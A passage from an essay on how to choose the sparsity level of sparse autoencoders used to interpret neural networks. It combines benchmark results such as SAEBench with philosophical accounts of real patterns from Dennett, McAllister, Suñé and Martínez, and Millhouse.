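Real activations may well contain all of these. Suppose that on a typical token a network has 50 features that are discrete directions, along with some circles and some dense variation. An SAE with an L0 of 50 might have to use some of its latents for the circles and dense variation to reduce the squared error. That would leave too few for the discrete features and make the SAE more likely to blend them. The L0 that best recovers the discrete features could then be well above 50, and it would depend on how much else the activation contains. An elbow near 200 is compatible with this kind of mixture, but also with a network that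 has about 200 discrete features active among those the SAE can hold.

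## Can the use made of the features decide how much error to tolerate?

If neither the data nor the network fixes one sparsity level, the purpose of the description might. In Dennett's example, Jones accepts 33% noise because quick predictions earn him enough money. An SAE's reconstruction can be used by an analyst, who reads or changes the latents, or in the network itself, where later layers take the activation as input. Analysts choose how much error to accept, but the later layers' sensitivity to error doesn't depend on who is studying them, so it might set a tolerance that no observer chose.

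### Different jobs, different L0

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight tests. Their main results are for SAEs with about 65,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with L0 ranging from 20 to 1,000.

| Purpose | What the test measures | L0 that did best |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining latents | whether a description of a latent predicts when it is active | low |
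| Detecting a concept | how well a single latent detects it | moderate, though ReLU SAEs above 200 scored highest of all |
| Removing a bias | whether switching off a few latents stops a classifier from using gender to guess a profession | moderate |
| Editing a fact | whether changing latents alters one fact and leaves related ones alone | above 400 |
| Separating classes | whether switching off one class's latents spares the other classes | above 400 |
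| Avoiding absorption | whether general latents respond in all the cases they should | high |

Karvonen and colleagues conclude that no single L0 is best for every task. They suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise, but they don't combine the tests into one score because the weights would be arbitrary. They suspect very sparse SAEs do badly at editing because each active latent has to carry several concepts. This is consistent with other researchers' finding of mixed latents at low L0 in artificial data.

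Some rows of the table deserve more trust than others. In his audit of these tests, Chanin found that the score for separating classes fell as SAEs trained for longer. On the bias test, a perfect SAE, which he built from the known features of artificial data, scored below 11 of 35 trained ones. The editing score was much steadier, with a standard deviation of 0.001 when he ran it five times on the same SAE. But he could not check it against known features, so we know only that it is repeatable.

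This leaves little guidance for finding circuits, the groups of latents that together produce some behaviour. The bias test comes from a method for finding circuits, so its result in favour of moderate L0 would be relevant if the test were sound. For steering, changing a network's behaviour by setting latents by hand, the editing result favours a high L0.

Removing knowledge is also a kind of steering. Karvonen and colleagues forced latents associated with biology to negative values and checked whether the model then failed questions about hazardous biology while still answering others correctly. Gemma 2 2B performed well enough on only one of the available question sets to make it usable. Ghosh and colleagues found that the score on this test depended more on the SAE's configuration than any other score in the suite did, so the best L0 for one SAE may not be the best for another.

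Even someone who knew the true features might still have to choose an L0 by purpose. Chanin trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on artificial activations built from 16,384 features, at L0 from 15 to 45. He measured how closely the latents' directions matched the true ones, and also whether latents were active on the right inputs. The match in direction stayed high as L0 rose, but for most designs the accuracy of the latents' activity peaked and then declined. A researcher who wants the directions can therefore use a denser SAE than one who wants reliable detectors. (These SAEs had room for only a quarter of the features, so the two measures might agree better at full width.)

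### What readability costs

Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, give figures for the trade between accuracy and readable latents. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on several vision models, including CLIP and a vision transformer (ViT) trained on labelled images. Their monosemanticity score measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to one another. Class purity is the share of those images that belong to the latent's most common class. These are the results for ordinary TopK SAEs on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs:

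| k | CLIP: explained variance | CLIP: monosemanticity | CLIP: purity | ViT: explained variance | ViT: monosemanticity | ViT: purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.775 | 0.498 | 0.220 | 0.776 | 0.346 | 0.244 |
| 64 | 0.824 | 0.464 | 0.150 | 0.808 | 0.239 | 0.127 |
| 128 | 0.873 | 0.424 | 0.103 | 0.839 | 0.155 | 0.065 |

The fall in purity is less serious than it looks. With 32 of 8,192 latents active, the average latent is active on 1 image in 256. Each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes contains 1 image in 1,000, so a latent active on 1 image in 256 can't have a purity above 0.256. The limit is 0.128 at k = 64 and 0.064 at k = 128. Latents that are active less often can exceed these limits, but the ViT figures follow them almost exactly. A latent that tracked "dog" perfectly would score lower than one that tracked "beagle", so lower purity may mean that the concepts are broader, not muddled.

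Better training can also reduce the tradeoff between monosemanticity and reconstruction error. Jacquier and colleagues added a penalty on the coefficients that TopK discards. For CLIP, this gave an SAE with k = 64 a monosemanticity of 0.505 and an explained variance of 0.824, both higher than those of the ordinary SAE with k = 32. The best k therefore depends on the training method as well as the purpose.

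### One purpose, two answers

Knowing what the features will be used for may not be enough to choose an L0. Zhong, Keith and Field (2026), in *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, used SAEs to estimate causal effects from texts. Suppose we want to know whether reading news on a phone makes people share it more. An article's topic may influence both which device people read it on and whether they share it, so we should compare phone readers with computer readers of similar articles. Zhong and colleagues used the SAE's latents to judge similarity. They used real texts but simulated the effect, so they knew its true value.

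Zhong and colleagues tried k = 8, 16, 32 and 64 in an SAE with 128 latents, on EU laws with several topic labels. Sparser SAEs generally gave estimates closer to the true effect and let them keep more of the texts, but denser SAEs gave confidence intervals that contained the true effect more often. They advise researchers to choose k based on which measure they care about.

Both results could come from the matching. When more latents are active, fewer texts match one another. Estimates from fewer texts vary more, so their confidence intervals are wider and more likely to contain the true effect. The paper's other results fit this explanation. With k = 32 and all the latents, matching kept 0.25% of the treated texts (the phone readers, in the news example). The typical error was 0.064, and 92% of the intervals contained the true effect. An older method based on topic models kept 20.9% of the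 treated texts and had a typical error of 0.035, but only 59% of its intervals contained the true effect. Someone who needs the best single estimate could reasonably prefer a different setting from someone who needs reliable confidence intervals.

### Dennett's costs and the analyst's

Leask and colleagues advise fitting an SAE's width to the task, and the same advice makes sense for sparsity. The practical considerations that Dennett listed also apply to analysts. An explanation with 20 latents is quicker to read than one with 400, but if the analyst is looking for signs that a model is deceiving its users, missing a latent may be much worse than reading a long list. Training and inspecting SAEs at many settings also takes time and computing power.

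But Jones has an advantage over many analysts, because he knows what he is betting on and can tell from his winnings whether his pattern is good enough. An analyst exploring an unfamiliar network may not know what there is to find, and so have no score for choosing an L0. The pragmatic method works best for someone who already has a task and a way to measure success.

### Replacing the activation with its reconstruction

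To measure the network's own sensitivity, researchers run it on some text and record its loss, the average of −log(probability) over the tokens that actually come next. They run it again with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activation at one layer, and once more with zeros there. If these losses are H, H\* and H₀, then

loss recovered = (H₀ − H\*) / (H₀ − H)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than zeros scores 0. Suppose the loss, in natural-log units, is 3 with the original activations, 3.45 with the reconstruction and 12 with zeros. The loss recovered is then 8.55/9, or 0.95, even though the rise of 0.45 means that the network typically gives the right token a probability 36% lower than before. The score is high mainly because using zeros raises the loss so much.

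Leask and colleagues report this measure for their GPT-2 SAEs, along with a version that uses the average activation instead of zeros. A selection of their figures:

| Width | L0 | Squared error | Loss recovered, against zeros | Loss recovered, against the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 0.915 | 0.876 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 0.955 | 0.937 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 0.965 | 0.949 |
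| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 0.971 | 0.958 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 0.980 | 0.970 |

If we require an SAE to recover 95% of the loss, the narrowest one that passes has 3,072 latents when the baseline is zeros and 12,288 when it is the average, even though the network is the same.

The figures also show no level of error below which further accuracy stops helping. Between 768 and 1,536 latents, each unit of squared error removed recovers about 5.4 percentage points of loss. Between 24,576 and 98,304, it still recovers about 2.6. Because the benefit shrinks gradually, somebody has to decide how much error to tolerate.

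If we measure error by its effect on the loss, error and description length can both be in bits, but adding them one for one gives the absurd result that the best SAE uses less than one latent per token. GPT-2 has 50,257 possible tokens, so guessing evenly gives a loss of 15.6 bits per prediction. There is one activation at a given layer for each prediction, so activations can't save more than 15.6 bits each on average. In the GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, describing a single active latent takes 21.6 bits. To get a useful SAE, we would have to count a bit of loss as worth many bits of description, so we would still have to choose the exchange rate λ.

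Squared error alone can't replace these tests, because errors of the same size can have different effects. SAE errors harm a model's predictions more than random changes of equal size, but no more than changes towards other real activations. A tolerance measured by adding random noise would therefore probably be too high for an SAE. Random changes may do less harm because they mostly affect directions in which real activations hardly vary, and which have little effect on later layers.

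### The task floor

Before comparing dictionaries, Fel and colleagues estimated how much accuracy a task needs. They rounded activations from the vision model DINOv3 more and more coarsely. At each step, they ran a trained linear probe (a simple classifier or predictor) on the rounded activations, without retraining it, and recorded how its performance declined.

Classification and segmentation (labelling the regions of an image) hardly suffered until rounding had removed about 20% of the variance. Depth estimation needed about 90% of the variance to keep 95% of its accuracy. Fel and colleagues treat these levels as the least variance a description must keep to be accurate enough for each task. Keeping more uses bits on detail the task doesn't need. They therefore set the distortion at 20% or 10% before comparing description lengths.

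Basing the tolerance on how the features will be used is better than picking a round number, though the exact value may not always matter. In the partly invented GPT-2 figures used to compare description lengths, an L0 of 16 is best at tolerances of both 10% and 20%.

However, rounding and SAEs make different kinds of error. Rounding adds a little noise to every number in the activation, while an SAE can leave out whole directions. Suppose everything about depth lies in one direction that carries 1% of the variance. An SAE could explain 99% of the variance and lose all the information about depth. In a 768-dimensional activation, rounding error equal to 10% of the variance would put only about 0.013% of the variance in that direction, and the probe could still read depth easily. So an SAE that meets the floor might still be useless for the task. Feeding the SAE's reconstructions to the same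 probes would test this.

The shape of the decline depends partly on how we score the task. A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so a small error in the scores usually doesn't change the answer. If "cat" leads "dog" by 2, shrinking the lead to 1 doesn't change the label. But if we convert the scores to probabilities in the usual way, the probability of "cat" drops from 88% to 73%, and the loss more than doubles. Depth is a quantity, so small errors count there too. The apparent threshold in classification may therefore come from scoring answers only as right or wrong, and not from a level of detail that the network doesn't use.

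The floor also comes from researchers' choices, not from the network as we had hoped. Researchers chose the tasks, trained the probes, and decided that 95% of the original accuracy was enough for depth. DINOv3 learned from images without labels, so its training didn't select for any of these tasks. A language model is a better case because its training rewarded predicting the next token. Even so, its predictions get smoothly worse as the SAE's error grows, and we still have to decide how much worse is acceptable.

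### One tolerance or many?

An average loss can hide the failure of a particular behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a behaviour depends on a feature present on 1 token in 10,000, and an SAE leaves it out. If the loss on those tokens rises by 3, the average rises by 0.0003. With the losses of 3 and 12 from the earlier example, the SAE would lose only 0.003% of the recoverable loss and pass almost any test based on average loss, even though it had destroyed the behaviour. If a safety researcher wanted to study that behaviour, the tolerance would have to apply to it separately.

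The error also varies systematically between inputs. Leask and colleagues' smallest GPT-2 SAE reconstructed "make sure" unusually badly because it had no latent for the phrase. They found the same pattern on average across the 657 latents that the next larger SAE had and the smallest one lacked. A limit on average error would let an SAE fail repeatedly on such inputs as long as it did well elsewhere.

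We have no reason to expect a single tolerance to suit all layers either. Later layers could shrink or amplify an error, and an error in an early layer passes through more of them. The GPT-2 figures come from layer 8 and the main Gemma results from layer 12, so we can't assume that an SAE at another layer could leave out as much. A tolerance based on the network's sensitivity would therefore be a long list of limits for different layers, inputs and behaviours, and someone would still have to decide how finely to divide them.

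### Does a tolerance choose the latents?

If we agreed on a limit, it would roughly fix the L0 for a given width, design and set of training data, because the loss recovered usually rises with L0. SAEs that meet the same limit could still learn different latents. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on 50 million tokens recovered nearly as much loss as those trained on 500 million, but only 29% of their latents matched closely in the Gemma comparison.

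Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, an SAE trained on a fixed share of it will learn the same latents as one trained on all of it. But the proof assumes that training comes close to the lowest possible loss and that every dictionary with that lowest loss has the same latents. It therefore doesn't cover many of the dictionaries that are good enough to fall within a tolerance.

Recovering more of the network's loss also doesn't guarantee that an SAE is better for the analyst. Karvonen and colleagues found that gated SAEs recovered more loss than P-annealing SAEs but suffered more from absorption. At L0 between 100 and 500, most designs recovered about the same loss, so this test alone gives an analyst little basis for choosing between them.

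*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) tested the connection more directly by training SAEs from the same collection for another 15 million tokens to reduce the harm their reconstructions did to the network's predictions. The ReLU SAEs became substantially better at detecting concepts and editing facts. The TopK SAEs changed by smaller amounts and less consistently. They improved at removing biases and separating classes, the two tests that Chanin advises against using, but got worse at editing facts and removing knowledge.

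## If several settings remain, are their features equally real?

Some sparsity settings are clearly bad, such as an L0 so high that the description is longer than the raw activation, but many others remain. Suppose two SAEs of equal width describe the same layer of GPT-2. The dense one is the public SAE, which has 65 active latents per token and leaves 7% of the variance unexplained. The sparse one has 16 and leaves 20% unexplained, an invented figure. The raw numbers for one activation take 5,376 bits. If the sender ignores the order of the latents, an exact description takes 5,006 bits with the dense SAE and 4,786 with the sparse one.

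By Dennett's test, both feature sets are real because both save bits. The sparse set saves more, but that doesn't make it more real, because the test only requires some saving. Choosing between them is a practical matter, as it was for Jones and Brown. Gładziejewski reads Dennett the same way. Whether a description compresses the data is a mathematical fact, but which compression is best depends on the user's aims and limits.

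McAllister points out that Dennett also wanted real patterns to support better-than-chance predictions about new cases. Both sets should meet this requirement if their dictionaries still save bits on text the SAEs weren't trained on.

### If any pattern is real, are they all?

McAllister thinks Dennett's test excludes too much. He defines a pattern as any component that we can subtract from the data, leaving a remainder that we call noise. Since we can subtract anything, we can divide a data set into pattern and noise in infinitely many ways. An SAE divides each activation into a reconstruction and an error, and our two SAEs divide it differently. His argument that all such patterns are real has four steps:

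1. The world causes the whole of any data set.
2. A pattern is one of the parts that add up to the data.
3. So some subset of the causes in the world produces each pattern.
4. An effect is evidence of its cause, so every pattern is evidence of some structure in the world.

The third step doesn't follow from the first two. Suppose the tide raises the sea by 5 centimetres and the wind raises it by another 2. The total is 7, which we can also write as 3 + 4. But no subset of these causes produces 3, because they can only produce 0, 2, 5 or 7. McAllister says that if a part had no cause, the total would be undetermined, yet the tide and the wind determine the total of 7. He could reply that causes divide further, since the moon and the sun both contribute to the tide. But 7 is also 100 − 93, and nothing has to be raising the sea by 100 centimetres.

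McAllister also argues that nobody has found a good way to separate real patterns from the rest. He thinks an acceptable test can't assume which structures the world contains or depend on our choices, as a rule like "noise below 10%" would. He rejects compression as a test because the amount it saves depends on the noise as well as the pattern. Suppose some structure produces a bar code pattern in a frame, and "bar code" gives the shortest description. By rearranging the other causes, we could make the dots look mostly like a chessboard. "Chessboard" would then give the shortest description, although nothing caused that pattern in the original frame.

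But if we arranged the other causes to make the dots look like a chessboard, something does cause the chessboard in the new frame. The example shows only that Dennett's test can miss a cause, since describing the frame as a bar code might no longer save any bits. Dennett accepts this, as his verdict on frame F shows. He is testing what the data contain, so someone who wants a list of a network's working parts needs another test.

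Dennett's test excludes arbitrary patterns. A random pattern of 900 dots takes 900 bits to state and gets about half the dots in a frame wrong. Correcting them takes another 900 bits, so the description is twice as long as the bit map. Requiring some saving isn't a matter of taste the way a 10% limit on noise would be, although the choice of code can affect borderline cases. The dense SAE saves 370 bits if the sender ignores the order of the latents, but only 68 otherwise.

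McAllister raises a similar objection to using prediction as a test. Any pattern will appear in new data at some noise level, so a prediction can fail only if the noise is higher than before, and he considers any cut-off for noise arbitrary. A better cut-off is whether the pattern still saves bits when used to encode the new data. An SAE that had memorised its training activations would fail this test.

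He is right that what one person discards as noise can be useful to someone else. Astrophysicists ignored the marks that atmospheric ozone left in their measurements of starlight, and Elizabeth Griffin later used those measurements to study how ozone levels changed during the twentieth century. Similarly, Engels and colleagues found latents in an SAE's error. But finding patterns in some noise doesn't show that every way of dividing the data finds one.

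Both of our feature sets are real on Dennett's view and on McAllister's, but this is a weaker claim on McAllister's, because a set of random directions would be real too. McAllister leaves open whether one structure can produce many patterns, though he suspects there are as many structures as patterns. If one structure can produce several patterns, the sparse and dense sets could both be evidence of the same features in the network.

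In his scientific examples, each pattern is traced to its own process, which we haven't done for the features of our two SAEs. Botanists found daily, several-day and seasonal patterns in a measure of photosynthesis in conifers. They traced the daily pattern to the conversion of certain pigments, the several-day one to changes in the leaves' water content, and the seasonal one to a changing ratio of pigments. We would have a comparable reason to accept both feature sets if we knew that the latents in each set had their own role in the network.

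### What does each set add to the other?

In *Real patterns and indispensability*, Suñé and Martínez build on the work of the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross, who wanted to count as real only the patterns needed to reconstruct the data in full. Suñé and Martínez also want to exclude redundant patterns, but they argue that Ladyman and Ross's definition doesn't achieve this, because it treats a pattern as redundant only if a simpler one reproduces all the data.

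Their alternative uses conditional Kolmogorov complexity. K(D|P) is the length of the shortest program that produces the data D when it has P as an input. A pattern Q that carries information about D is dispensable if there is another pattern P for which

K(D|P, Q) = K(D|P) and K(P) < K(Q)

A pattern Q is dispensable for a data set D if a simpler pattern P contains all the information about D that Q does. A pattern is real if it carries information about at least one data set for which it isn't dispensable.

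To show the difference, Suñé and Martínez take three random strings of 200 megabytes each, A1, A2 and A3. They join these to form A, and the data D are two copies of A. They also make a string Q, which is A1 followed by 200 megabytes of unrelated noise.

| String | Size (MB) | What remains to be described in D (MB) | Dispensable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | almost 0 | no |
| A1 | 200 | 400 | no |
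| Q | 400 | 400 | yes, because A1 is simpler and just as informative |

No string shorter than 600 megabytes can reproduce D, so Ladyman and Ross's definition accepts Q even though half of Q is useless. The new definition rejects Q but accepts both A and A1. A1 adds no information about D beyond what A contains, but A doesn't make A1 dispensable because A1 is simpler. The new definition is therefore more lenient than what Ladyman and Ross originally aimed for, since A alone is enough to reconstruct D.

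If our sparse description is nested in the dense one, the two are like A1 and A. The sparse set adds nothing once we have the dense one, but we keep it because it is simpler. We keep the dense set because it reduces the bits needed for the error by 581 per token. If the sets are rivals, each may add something to the other. So when we compare only these two, neither gives us a reason to drop the other.

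GPT-2 itself could make both sets of latents dispensable, because a copy of it and the text reproduce the activations exactly and take only about 18 bits per token over a billion tokens. The sparse set's latents take 302 bits per token by the usual code. A cleverer program could compute the latents from GPT-2 and the text, though, so the true complexities may be much closer. This argument is weaker against single latents. The average latent in the dense SAE is active on 0.26% of tokens, and recording its activity takes about 0.04 bits per token. That is far less than GPT-2 and the text take, so they can't make that latent dispensable.

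Suñé and Martínez would probably welcome this difference, because they think scientists mostly study partial patterns. Their example is CpG islands, stretches of DNA in which one pair of bases is unusually common. Biologists find these islands important, even though knowing where they are isn't enough to reconstruct a genome. A latent for French text is the same kind of partial pattern.

Their definition uses K(D|P), which doesn't count the bits needed to state P. Dennett's test avoids this weakness. The top five rows of frame F, for example, are 450 random dots. Someone who has them needs only 450 more bits to complete the frame, so the rows carry information about it, and nothing simpler can replace them. By the formula they are a real pattern, although Dennett says frame F has none. Suñé and Martínez intend "pattern" to mean something that makes data compressible, so they could add the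 requirement that a pattern save more bits than it takes to state.

With that addition, the dense set does worse than the sparse one. It takes 801 more bits for the latents and saves only 581 on the error. The dense set still beats the bit map, but it isn't worth adding to the sparse set. This result depends on the invented 20%. If the sparse set left 30% of the variance unexplained, the extra latents would save roughly as many bits on the error as they take.

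The definition also gives odd results for SAEs that differ only in seed. Suppose two dictionaries carry the same information about the activations because they use different pairs of directions to describe the same planes. If one dictionary is even one bit simpler, the other is dispensable under the definition. But Kolmogorov complexity depends slightly on the programming language, so switching languages could change which dictionary is dispensable.

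### How hard is it to find the pattern in the network?

Dennett treats a high-level model, such as a description of the Game of Life in terms of gliders, as a compressed record of the details beneath it. In *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2021), Tyler Millhouse argues that data scientists' practice complicates this interpretation and undermines the usual justification for real patterns. SAE research gives his argument some support. Researchers seldom encode the reconstruction error, and when Bricken and colleagues tried to choose SAEs by total information, the measure didn't correspond to how interpretable the latents seemed. But people can have other reasons for choosing among patterns that all pass Dennett's test, so their practice doesn't show that the test is wrong.

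Millhouse also proposes a criterion based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. By this criterion, a system instantiates a pattern well if a short program can translate the system's states into the pattern's terms and the translation is faithful to the system. This is closer to what SAE researchers want to know than a bit count, because it concerns the relation between the network and the description.

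An SAE's encoder is a program of this kind. With 25,000 latents, it takes about 134 million bits at 7 bits per number, whatever the L0, so its length doesn't distinguish our two sets. Length does count against an SAE with a separate latent for every activation. The criterion also gives us a reason to object to absorption, because a program that recovers the full category has to list every latent that absorbed part of it.

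The dense set is probably more faithful, because it reconstructs the activations more accurately. But a description with 65 latents per token is harder to use than one with 16. To balance simplicity against faithfulness, we have to decide how much of one to give up for the other, which is the same problem as choosing λ.

### Patterns or algorithms?

A 2026 exchange in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* raised similar questions about grammar. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald argue that language models learn real linguistic structure but don't replace linguistic theory. They treat this structure as real patterns in Dennett's sense. A theory of grammar can be right about how people or models use language even if no single circuit in a brain or network corresponds to it.

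In a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, the philosopher Raphaël Millière argued that they underplay what mechanistic interpretability can discover. He thinks language models implement specific algorithms, which researchers can test for using causal abstraction. They change a variable in a proposed algorithm, make the corresponding change inside the network, and check whether the results match. Suppose the algorithm has a variable for whether the subject is plural. After "The keys to the cabinet", changing the network's representation of that variable from plural to singular should make the network give "is" a higher probability than "are".

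We could test our two feature sets in the same way, by checking whether their latents work as variables in an algorithm the network follows. Both sets might pass, because we could correctly predict the effects of changing either a single latent for "Canadian city" or separate latents for "Canada" and "city", at different levels of detail. But latents like the inert ones Bal found, whose removal doesn't affect the output, would fail however many bits they saved.

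In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) take a more strongly realist view. They think a network contains an idealised explanation of its own behaviour, which they call the ur-explanation. In their view, any other explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the network's internal steps. They measure this formally by how closely the explanation reproduces the activations at each layer.

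By that definition, our dense set is more faithful than the sparse one because it has a lower error. But a plain copy of the activations would be more faithful still. The definition can also favour the wrong latents. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, when L0 was too low, an SAE with mixed latents had a lower error than one with the true features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that an explanation must also help people understand, which a zip file generally doesn't. This requirement excludes the plain copy, but it makes the choice of L0 depend partly on the reader.

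In another commentary, *The language of real patterns*, Nefdt and Ladyman connect real patterns with the modal structure of models, which is roughly what the models imply about what could and couldn't happen. An earlier paper by Ladyman and Nefdt, *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, argued that language models are good scientific models of some aspects of language because they can capture its modal structure. To meet this standard, an SAE should do more than reconstruct the activations it has seen; its latents should also support correct predictions about what the network would do with other inputs or after an intervention.

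In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, their reply to the commentaries, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) report that Nefdt and Ladyman also ask whether the patterns are in the language or in the head. Nefdt and Ladyman further ask whether the paper has Dennett's picture backwards, since simple rules produce complex patterns in the Game of Life, whereas Futrell and Mahowald see linguistic theory as a simpler account of something messy. Futrell and Mahowald answer that beliefs are a better comparison. People believe that the moon isn't made of cheese even if they have never thought about it. Nothing in their heads has to correspond to this belief, but attributing it to them still helps predict what they will do.

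Where a pattern is located matters for SAEs too, because some latents may reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the network learned. Futrell and Mahowald agree with Millière that causal interventions are promising, but they warn that an overly flexible interpretability method can find structure that isn't there. They expect less clear-cut answers than Millière does about which algorithms a model uses.

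### Latents that recur

Two feature sets can be equally real even if some of their latents have a better claim to being real than others. To apply Dennett's test to one latent, we can remove it and see whether the description gets longer. Sending a direction in GPT-2's activation space takes 5,376 bits. Suppose that each time a latent is active, it saves 50 bits after subtracting the bits needed to send its activation. It then has to be active about 108 times to save as many bits as its direction takes to send. If it is active on one token in 100 million, this takes nearly 11 billion tokens of text. The same latent could therefore fail the test on one collection of text and pass on a larger one.

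Recurrence across seeds is also evidence. Many frequent latents appear whatever the seed, while rarer ones often don't. Two random directions in 768 dimensions almost never have a cosine similarity as high as 0.7, so chance can't plausibly explain a latent that keeps reappearing. The cause could be a feature of the network, but it could also be a regularity in the text or a bias shared by all the training runs.

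Changing the seed can't rule out a bias that comes from the sparsity setting. If low L0 makes every sparse SAE blend "country" with "North America", the blend will recur across seeds. Training SAEs at a higher L0 as well could reveal the blend, but only if we compare directions closely, since a blended latent can have a similarity of 0.95 with the pure one. To check whether latents come from regularities in the text rather than from what the network learned, we could train SAEs on a copy of the network with random weights and see whether latents for the same concepts still appear.

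A latent that appears at only one sparsity level may still be a real pattern, because a dense SAE has room for weak features that a sparse one has to leave out. Suppose we train ten SAEs at each setting. If a latent appears in nine of the dense SAEs and none of the sparse ones, it is probably a pattern that we can find only when we tolerate little noise. If it appears in only one of the dense SAEs, recurrence gives us no reason to trust it, and we have to judge it by how many bits it saves and what it does in the network.

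Latents that don't match may also be different descriptions of the same thing. In McAllister's example, nineteenth-century physicists explained the current in a wire one way when a magnet moved past the wire and another way when the wire moved past the magnet. Einstein noted that the measurements were the same in both cases and concluded that there was only one phenomenon. Similarly, if two dictionaries give identical reconstructions and support the same predictions, we have little reason to treat their different directions as different discoveries about the network.

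Dennett couldn't make recurrence part of what it means for a pattern to be real, because he allows for real patterns that nobody has found. Ten SAEs might all miss a pattern that would save bits. But he could accept recurrence as evidence that a latent didn't come from the accidents of one training run, and as a guide to betting, because predictions are safer where two imperfect patterns agree.

The further claim that only recurring latents are real depends on the assumption that every real pattern has a source in the network that any good method would find. That assumption is close to Fodor's view of beliefs, which Dennett rejects. But Dennett can still agree that recurring latents limit the indeterminacy between our two sets. Brown and Jones agree about most of what Ella does and disagree about the rest. Similarly, if the sparse and dense sets share most of their frequent latents, they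 can conflict only in how they describe what the shared latents leave out.
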